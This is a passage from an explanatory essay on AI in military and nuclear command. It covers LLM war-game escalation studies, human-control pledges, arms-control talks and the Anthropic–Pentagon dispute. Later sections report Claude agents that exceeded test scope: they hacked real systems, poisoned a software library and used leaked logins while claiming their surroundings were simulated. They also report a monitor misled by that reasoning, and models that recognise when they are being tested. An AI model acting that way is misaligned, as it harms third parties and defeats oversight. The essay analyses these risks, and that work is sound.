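A model's behaviour in a crisis is also a poor guide to its answers on other nuclear questions. Gemini most often recommended no escalation, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control in 69% of its answers. All eight models almost always advised countries against acquiring nuclear weapons.

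### Why the two studies look so different

Nuclear use is rare in the benchmark and common in Payne's games, partly because the benchmark involves one decision, whereas Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If turns were independent, a model with a 10% chance of making a nuclear threat on each turn would make at least one in 81% of 16-turn games. A model with a 1% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use at least one in 15% of those games.

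Repetition could therefore explain why a model that seldom makes threats in single questions makes them in most long games. It cannot explain why Claude reached the level of tactical use in 12 of 14 games, even allowing for threats and accidents counted as use. The two studies used different versions of Claude and Gemini, but both used GPT-5.2. Payne's models also faced an opponent who was escalating against them and had a game to win.

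### Playing to win

Payne's game measured success by control of territory, and a nuclear strike could win it outright. In a real all-out nuclear war, both countries would lose most of what they were fighting for. A model that follows such rules may be choosing moves to win a game, so its moves don't necessarily show what it would advise a government to do.

The briefings pushed the models in the same direction. One included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Payne calls Gemini "the Madman" for its unpredictable play, but some of that personality was written into the briefing, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Gemini was playing that leader in several of the passages he quotes.

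This objection only partly succeeds, because all three models had similar briefings and behaved differently. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained through entire games that it was losing. Payne suspects that training on human ratings, which tends to reward mild answers, gave it a preference for restraint that only a deadline could overcome. He cannot prove this without access to OpenAI's training records. A government at war would also tell its advisers to win, so a model that becomes reckless when told to win has a real fault.

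### Fiction and wording

A model may also treat an invented crisis as fiction. Much of its training text about nuclear war is strategy, history or novels, and in novels the crisis usually gets worse. The benchmark reduces this problem by naming real countries, and some models did reason from real policy. A quarter of sampled answers on China's behalf mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model can still recognise that a multiple-choice question about China isn't a real decision, and models can also mistake an invented situation for a real one, or the reverse.

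Human players also know they are in a game. The best check would be to give people and models the same task, as Lamparth and colleagues did, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included a human comparison. Without one, nobody can say whether 23% is a high rate of nuclear threats for these scenarios or roughly the rate generals would produce.

Wording also makes the results less certain. Jensen and colleagues cite Shrivastava, who found that rephrasing a military crisis changed models' decisions, and Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An army that settled on one wording would know only how the model responds to that wording.

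Fixed answer choices may also understate how readily models bargain. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. Many of the alternatives they proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options offered conditional cooperation.

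Developers have also released newer models since these tests. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they used, and their eight models differed enough that the results give little basis for predicting how another model would behave.

### Advice instead of authority

No state is known to have given a language model authority over a war or nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes doing so. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. The games are therefore a poor forecast of how a real war would go.

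The simulations are more informative about models as advisers. If a model that drafts options for a commander behaves as the models did in Payne's games, none of those options will be a concession. Jensen and colleagues worry that staff who regularly see nuclear threats among the recommendations will gradually come to regard such threats as normal.

Inconsistent recommendations would be easier to deal with than consistently bad ones. A staff could ask a model the same question five times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning, much as NORAD's officers did when their command posts showed different numbers of missiles. This would flag many of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations, since 78% of them came from questions on which its five answers were mixed. It would not detect a bad recommendation that a model made every time.

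The harm a model does as an adviser depends on how people respond to its advice, which none of the language-model studies here measured. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in 20% of crises and officers rejected nine of every ten such recommendations, the advice would lead to a threat in 2% of crises. If they rejected half, it would lead to a threat in 10%. An experiment could estimate the actual effect by giving officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and comparing their decisions.

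## What has kept states from handing over more?

States already own weapons, such as Patriot and the Altius drone, that could do more on their own than their users have sometimes allowed, though no treaty required this restraint.

### Commanders' own interest in control

Commanders dislike losing control, and this has restrained automation most consistently in nuclear weapons. The best evidence suggests that the Soviet Union kept a crew in Perimeter's bunker even when some of its officials thought war was near. The restraint was much weaker in air defence, where the US Army dropped its guidance against automatic mode once Iraq was firing Scuds. A general who lets a battery fire by itself gives up one small decision and still runs the war, so he has less reason to resist.

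The alternative to a machine is often a subordinate, whom a leader may trust even less. Perimeter could launch missiles whose local crews were dead, and presumably could also have launched them if the crews had refused. A leader who fears disobedience may therefore see automation as a way to keep control.

Organisations can also acquire an interest in delegating. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the American military's 12th combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that run its operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo set deadlines two months later for firming it up. Officers in the new command may want tight control over their weapons, but their careers will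 depend on autonomy in a way that bomber generals' careers did not.

### Directive 3000.09

Under Directive 3000.09, senior Pentagon officials must review an autonomous weapon before the department develops it and again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over it and that realistic tests show it works as intended.

Many weapons need no review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle, provided those systems do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Such a need is most likely to arise in war, so officials can skip the review most easily when haste is most likely to cause mistakes.

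The directive is also department policy rather than law, so the department can rewrite it. After the White House ordered a revision, Just Security argued that the definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. Even a small change could affect which weapons need senior review. If an operator draws a box on a map and tells a drone to attack any tank inside it, the drone is autonomous under the present definitions, because the operator has chosen a type of target and not a particular group. If a new definition counted drawing the box as selecting the targets, the same drone would become semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

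Neither version would reach software that only proposes targets, as Maven did at Minab.

### "Appropriate" in Britain and NATO

In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It added that setting a system's limits beforehand could count as involvement. In 2014 the government had told Parliament that a human assessed every target in British operations. The two don't strictly conflict, because the 2014 statement described what the forces did and the 2022 policy sets a minimum. But British forces could now meet the policy with much less human involvement than the government described in 2014.

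NATO members agreed in 2021 that people must bear clear responsibility for military AI and be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly. A crew that had only five seconds to press a stop button would arguably meet these requirements.

The wording is vague for a good reason. A rule that required two minutes of review would make missile defence impossible and would still be too lax for bombing a building. But an officer who cuts checking during a war can say that the circumstances made less checking appropriate, and a critic won't find much in the British or NATO formula to quote in reply.

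### Whom would a machine commander obey?

Politics is also a consideration in China, because the armed forces belong to the Communist Party. Mao's rule that "the Party commands the gun" is still doctrine, and political commissars share authority with commanders. A machine that made command decisions would have to fit into this arrangement. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that researchers at a college of the National Defence University had built an "AI commander" to play the top role in simulated wars, and that the military confined it to the laboratory.

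Some Chinese officers have had reasons to want machines to do more. Elsa Kania's 2017 report for CNAS, *Battlefield Singularity*, described Chinese strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human thought. The Chinese military press has complained for years about the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or handle surprises. Leaders with so little faith in their officers might prefer to leave some of these decisions to software.

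Others are sceptical. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed Chinese journal articles for a 2024 report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, and found that their authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could not trust. But journal articles are weak evidence of what units would do in a war, and China has not fought a major one since 1979. Party control may be a strong barrier to letting a machine command a campaign, but is probably a weaker one to letting a drone choose a target within limits the party's commanders have set.

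China's diplomats have left room for such drones. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they were lethal, worked without human intervention at any stage, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and could learn on their own to exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, any weapon that people can switch off is acceptable.

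### Promises about nuclear weapons

Seven nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but their wording differs. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. The last column shows whether each pledge also covers the warnings and advice leaders receive before they decide.

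| State | Pledge | Warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions (May 2026) | Yes |
| Britain | "Human political control" at all times (June 2022), and a joint paper with France and the United States (August 2022) | Yes, in the joint paper |
| France | The joint paper, which its 2026 report on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recalls | Yes |
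| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", with the United States (November 2024) | No |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" (2026 NPT report) | Unclear |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over the decision, and endorsed a 2024 summit text that goes further | Yes, in the summit text |

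Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the November 2024 statement together, which gives it some weight, but it covers only the final decision. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 adds that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and keep the relevant weapons under their control, though a person can be responsible for a launch without having much say in it. Russia's "decisive role" is also compatible with Perimeter if a crew gives the last order.

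The American promise has changed slightly since 2022, when the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Trump administration's version omits "all actions critical to" and adds "in all cases". The older wording seems to require a person at every critical step, while the newer wording might require only one person somewhere in the chain. The change may also be purely editorial.

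None of the pledges in the table, even the broader ones, defines how a person should check an AI system's estimate that a warning is real. In an example from earlier sections, a confirmed warning was 84% likely to be real, and leaders who trusted their ability to retaliate later would launch only above 91%. If an AI system gave a figure of 98%, they would launch. A human would still have received the warning, discussed it and given the order, so the launch would arguably break none of the pledges.

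Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle "necessary" but "insufficient" for this reason. He worries that hurried commanders will choose from a list of options written by software, and that the nuclear states have held no sustained talks on how to put their promises into practice. He wants them to discuss "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. These blocks would not prevent software from misleading a president.

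No nuclear crisis between the major powers has tested these promises. The narrow promise, that a person will decide whether to launch, would probably hold because leaders want to keep that decision anyway.

### The law in December 2026

Congress has put part of the nuclear pledge into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The policy applies only after the president has decided, so it does not cover AI used for warning or advice.

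For other weapons, Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorization act for 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Apart from the 1987 restriction on missile defence, Congress has left the Pentagon to decide how much human judgment is enough for these weapons, though the notification and reporting requirements make it harder to loosen the directive quietly.

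In December 2025, most governments in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems (*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). It also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

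Britain and France voted against the resolution although they had already promised what it called for, and the text took note of their promise. Either of two other passages could explain their votes. One was a request that nuclear states tell other governments how they apply the principle, and the other described disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

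The United States has become more hostile to UN resolutions on military AI. It supported a broad one in 2024, but in November 2025 it opposed a similar one, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime". The resolution mainly asked states to discuss the subject, which they did in June 2026 at the first UN meeting on it. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting's purpose.

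### Geneva

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons would go further than any of this. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed one for more than ten years in Geneva, where every decision needs consensus. By December 2025, their expert group had provisionally agreed on a definition that covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

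This definition would cover the Russian V2U drone if it finds and attacks targets by itself, and probably also a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, so a ban would need an exemption for defensive systems. The definition would not cover Lavender, the Gospel or Maven, which propose targets to people.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations committee. In October, 163 countries backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But the convention's review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

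Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays accounts of the week from Politico and NPR. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers such as the European Union. It also blocked formal negotiations throughout, so delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and voluntary parts. Negotiators announced the compromise at 4:30 on the Saturday morning.

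Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted it. In Switzerland's favour, the parties have at last agreed to draft something, and the need for consensus ruled out a stronger result. But a state that intends to block a binding text in 2028 had little reason to object to two years of drafting.

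Russia and the United States have a legal argument against a treaty as well as an interest in avoiding one. Russia says that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, which is true, since an indiscriminate attack is illegal whoever or whatever carries it out. Supporters of a treaty answer that those laws assume a person judges each attack. A new rule could set out when that person must be there. By Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states favour binding rules or are open to them.

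The supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997. That would avoid the veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. Wartime pressure can also weaken such limits. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, while most members further from the war stayed in.

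### How could anyone check?

Although rivals cannot see what a weapon's software will do, a state could still let them check some of what it has done. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme based on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. In outline:

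1. When a weapon fires, its owner records what the operator saw and did, and when.
2. The owner sends the hash of that record to an international body, which learns nothing else about the attack.
3. After a disputed attack, or at random, inspectors ask for the record itself.
4. They calculate its hash. If it matches the one on file, the owner has not altered the record since sending the hash.

If a state let machines choose the target in one attack out of 100, inspectors who examined 100 random attack records would have a 63% chance of finding at least one such case, and a 95% chance with 300 records. The records could also show how long each operator took to approve a target, which would have been useful in Gaza.

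This works only if the records are accurate when they are made. A state could fake a record as the weapon fires or leave out an attack, though satellite images or wreckage might expose the omission. A record of an officer's approval would not show whether the officer had thought about the decision. A state at war would also refuse to open its files until the fighting ended, so the scheme could not reassure an enemy during a crisis, though it could help settle blame afterwards.

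For nuclear weapons, inspectors could look at hardware. There are few launch sites, and it is easier to see whether a launcher can fire without someone turning a key than to understand a million lines of software. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases, with covers over the warheads to protect secrets. Warning software would be much harder to inspect, because its owner would have to reveal what its sensors miss. Verification is therefore more practical for the launch itself, which leaders already want to control, than for the advice that comes before it.

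Kimball proposes regular reports by military officials and independent audits, which could begin without a treaty. In ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, says that all five major nuclear powers have funded the institute's new centre on AI. He also says that AI is spreading into so many tasks, including early warning, that it is "quite difficult to say" when people lose control.

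### A limit set by a supplier

A company can also refuse to allow some uses of its AI. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under contracts that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline of the dispute, with dates from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk" in the department's systems, and three days later officials ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

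The war with Iran began two days after Anthropic's refusal. The Pentagon used Claude alongside Maven in combat while calling Claude a risk. This makes the danger look less urgent than the label suggests, although no military can replace software immediately.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel government designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The two cases concern different laws, so both rulings can stand for now.

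The government's case rests on the influence that the maker of a language model, unlike the maker of an artillery shell, keeps over its product after delivery. The company trains the model to refuse some requests, supplies the updates and may also run it on its own computers. If it objects to a mission, it might therefore be able to weaken the system partway through. The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, makes the broader point that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers.

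Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also said the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

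The worry about influence is reasonable, but it applies to every company that trains models for the military. A supplier that accepts any lawful use could also change its model without telling anyone. Anthropic's open objections gave officials a specific reason to expect trouble, but they can plan around an open restriction more easily than a hidden one. Officials who only wanted fewer restrictions could have bought from a competitor. The designation goes further, because it also covers contractors that use Claude in the department's systems.

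Anthropic kept its two prohibitions during a war, at the risk of losing a major customer. But one company's refusal limits a military only until another company replaces it, as Palantir replaced Google on Project Maven. The prohibitions also allowed a great deal of military work. Claude could help staff identify points of interest in Iran without breaking either one, as long as people chose the targets.

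## Where do the older cases fail to apply to AI?

People who build new automated systems often ignore the history of the old ones. In 2017 Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, summed up their attitude as "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply." He answered that the technology may be the easiest part to fix and the human problems are often the hardest. No language model could draft a battle plan when he wrote that. His warnings about people have held up well, but AI differs from Patriot and NORAD's computers in ways that make some of the older lessons too pessimistic and others too optimistic.

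### Written rules and learned behaviour

Patriot's written rules were too crude to distinguish a British Tornado from a missile. Learned software can combine many weak clues. Given the right data, it might have used the Tornado's course towards its base, the flights due back that hour and how often British transponders failed, even if nobody had written a rule about any of them. This is a good reason to expect AI to distinguish aircraft from missiles better than older automation did.

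Learned software also makes mistakes that people would not. Amoroso and colleagues cite research on finding inputs that AI misreads but a person would read correctly. An enemy that obtained a copy of a military classifier could search for such inputs in private, then paint or fly its aircraft so that the classifier misreads them. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that corrupted training data can also skew a system's output, and that its owner can't see inside the system to find out why.

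### One job and many jobs

Patriot's software classified radar tracks and fired at some of them, so its mistakes endangered only what flew within range. By contrast, a headquarters may use one language model to summarise intelligence, draft a plan from the summary and then check the plan. A false assumption in the summary could carry over into the plan and go unnoticed in the check. If ten headquarters use the same model, they may make the same mistake, and each will take the others' agreement as confirmation.

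But a program with wider knowledge would have helped in some of the nuclear false alarms, without anyone having to write a rule about the relevant facts beforehand. In 1995, software that processed both diplomatic messages and radar tracks could have matched Norway's notice of its research rocket to the track within seconds. In 1960, software supplied with current news would have had the information that Khrushchev was in New York.

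Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI might be less affected by the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions. But they warn that its abilities improve unevenly, so it may miss things that people grasp intuitively. They cite Kenneth Payne's argument that AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

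Which jobs, then, are safer to give it? Herbert Lin of Stanford University, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists conditions that make a use of AI around nuclear weapons less risky:

- mistakes would do little harm
- companies already use AI for something similar
- people have time to review the output
- someone can compare the output with a known right answer
- the rest of the system still works if the AI fails
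- a separate mechanism can limit the damage from a failure

Patriot in automatic mode fails the first and third conditions but does well on the fourth, since an object either is a missile or isn't. AI that drafts a campaign plan is almost the reverse, because the staff may have days to review the plan but can't look up the correct one. Lin therefore thinks AI is better suited to problems with a measurable answer, such as finding the best flight path for a cruise missile, than to recommending courses of action. More time would have helped the Patriot crews a great deal, but it helps less when reviewers have nothing definite to check a plan against.

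### Pressure that ends and pressure that stays

The best argument for automating air defence is that people cannot slow down an incoming missile to get more time to decide. That argument does not apply to much of what armed forces now want from AI, which is more and better plans, because a commander can usually give planners another hour.

Having more plans also creates a problem, because a commander may not have time to read them all. Suppose an AI system drafts 50 plans overnight and each takes 30 minutes to read carefully. That is 25 hours of reading, so the commander will read only the few that the software ranks highest, and the ranking will largely determine which plan is chosen.

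A Patriot crew has reason to use automatic mode only while missiles are coming. But if a headquarters finds that AI's plans lead to fewer deaths than its own, it will have a lasting reason to use them, and any officer who overrules the software will have to explain why. Deferring to the software may even be right. Patriot's history offers little guidance here, since nobody thought the system was better than a general at strategy.

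### A switch and a skill

The US Army was slow to back away from Patriot's automatic mode, but any crew could change the setting in moments. Staff at a headquarters who have forgotten how to plan can't regain the skill that quickly. Suppose 30% of a headquarters' planners move on each year, and their replacements only ever plan with AI. After five years, just 17% of the staff would have planned an operation without it.

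The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Designers expect a person to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the hardest cases, but that person has had little practice even with easy cases.

Lost skills could also change who has influence. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that automated command will move decisions up to political and strategic leaders, who may bypass their qualified staff and undercut commanders below them. If a machine can produce a plan, leaders have less need to consult officers who might object to it.

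This is partly an old problem, because the Army also cut the training of Patriot crews once it trusted the system. Institutions can recover a skill if they notice in time that they might need it. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because it feared that an enemy could disrupt GPS. AI might also make practice easier, because it could play the enemy at any hour for very little money. A staff that now holds one or two large exercises a year could hold a small one every week and switch off its planning software for some of them.

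### Agents that exceed their instructions

Patriot had no aims of its own. When it shot down the F-18, it did what its settings required. AI agents, however, are trained to complete tasks, and they sometimes do so in ways that nobody authorised. Developers cannot yet guarantee that such agents will always behave as intended, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

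In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to find hidden data on a target machine. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests, and the models could reach the real internet. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

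Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic first accepted this as an honest mistake, then changed its mind. The company's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Another Claude model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that someone had built a replica of the whole internet.

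NORAD had the opposite problem in November 1979, when its computers presented simulated data as real. Unlike the officers who rejected that warning, the models had a task that a false alarm would have disrupted, and treating everything as unreal allowed them to continue it. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". People do it too, as the *Vincennes* operator probably did when he kept reporting that the aircraft was descending. But the crew of the *Vincennes* could have checked the machine's correct record, whereas with an AI agent, the same software may both gather the evidence and misread it.

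Armed forces would be especially vulnerable to this fault because they use much of the same equipment in exercises and in war. An agent that mistook a real attack order for part of an exercise might accept harm it would otherwise avoid.

The problem was how far the models would go to finish an assigned task. Anthropic found no goals beyond that task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Mythos 5 also went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs in AISI's own tests, with effects on real people, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They got similar results with other companies' models,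 though Mythos 5 stood out.

An agent can also hold back in a way that Patriot could not. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in one of the four incidents, went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, so a working way to abort might have prevented that incident.

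Newer models also did better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two later models. Even 31% would be alarming in a weapon. Anthropic thinks the rates are higher than a fixed test would produce, because the program running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour during the runs.

### Faults with no known cause

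Investigators traced the false track that led to the shooting down of the F-18 to interference between radars, and the erroneous twos in NORAD's warning data to a faulty chip. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause, though the fault had generally become rarer in later models and adding more alignment training reduced it. A developer may therefore be able to reduce a fault without understanding it, but this is less reassuring than replacing a chip, because the fault may return under untested conditions.

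The contrast with older machines is easy to exaggerate, since NORAD's investigators never managed to reproduce the failure of November 1979. AI also lets investigators rerun a decision with different information, which they could not do before. Admiral Fogarty could not put the captain of the *Vincennes* back in his chair with the correct altitude on the big screen to see whether he would still fire, but Anthropic's researchers could run that kind of test on Mythos 5 as many times as they liked. They could not safely rely on the model's explanation of its own behaviour, however, and Anthropic now regrets having done so in its first report.

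Rivals have even less evidence to rely on. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, draw a comparison with a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and any trained expert could check the result. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

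### Keeping the second source separate

An AI system that combined satellites, radars and intelligence into one estimate might use all the data better than any officer, but still remove the independent check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A president who reads that an attack is "72% likely" cannot tell whether two sensors weakly agree or one reports 200 missiles while the other shows nothing. In 1979, that second kind of conflict showed that the alarm was false. Lin worries that such a system would give leaders false confidence.

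A second AI system would be a weak substitute for a second sensor. Suppose each of two programs raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on one day in a million. But two programs trained on similar data and fed by the same sensors will share many mistakes. If the second repeats half of the first's errors, both will be wrong on one day in 2,000.

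Designers could instead build a system that keeps the sources apart and highlights disagreements between them. It would list the sensors that ought to have detected the missiles by now, mark those that had, and flag missiles arriving in an order that no attacker would choose. Colonel Odom reasoned this way about a single radar in 1978. Software could make the same checks for every sensor at once, and for an officer who lacked Odom's experience. Lin agrees that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster.

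The officer would still need to see the raw data, because a machine's explanation can mislead. Anthropic uses a program to check records of its models' actions for dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the program to treat everything as simulated. When researchers deleted the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the program flagged about 50%. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were also much more likely to recognise a real system when given single results from the incident without the history.

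In another incident, the model's reasoning helped the monitor catch it, but probably only because the model had identified the harm and written about it. It may be safest for an officer to look at the sensor readings before reading the AI's account of them.

### Testing for a war that nobody has fought

Su and colleagues describe a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI on. This matters less for recognising a launch, since countries have launched thousands of rockets where each other's sensors could detect them, but it matters a great deal for judging whether a launch means war. Developers can train the software on invented attacks, but it will then learn what the developers think an attack looks like.

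Testers need about 30 years of data without a false alarm to be 95% confident that false alarms will come less than once in ten years on average. AI has an advantage because a computer can replay 30 years of recordings in days, while a Patriot crew could never work through that much. However, the recordings would contain no nuclear attack, and few weeks in which both sides were moving their forces and expecting one.

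Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In one pre-release check, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering this need not change what a model does, but Anthropic's reviewers, using tools that read a model's internal activity, linked awareness of a test to a definite choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 records they examined, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company does not say in which direction the choices changed, or by how much.

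When a model suspects it is being tested, the effect on its behaviour is hard to predict. If it behaves well because of the suspicion, it will look safer than it is. But in Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model thought its surroundings were at least partly fake in every run with severe harm, so for that model the suspicion seems to have removed a restraint. Older tests had a milder form of this defect, since the crews in Aegis's sea trials could work out roughly when a mock attack would come, although the machine itself could not detect this.

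A model's peak ability is also a poor guide to its consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when all four variants had to be answered correctly four times each.

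If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of groups. The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Testers can therefore find many of the weak spots by asking the same question repeatedly in different words. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved reading images, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. This weakness matters for an army that uses AI to study satellite pictures.

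Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which made the test harder for the models. Individual volunteers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. On a single try, the best models did better than an individual volunteer, but nobody measured how consistent the volunteers would have been over 16 tries.

### What has not changed for people

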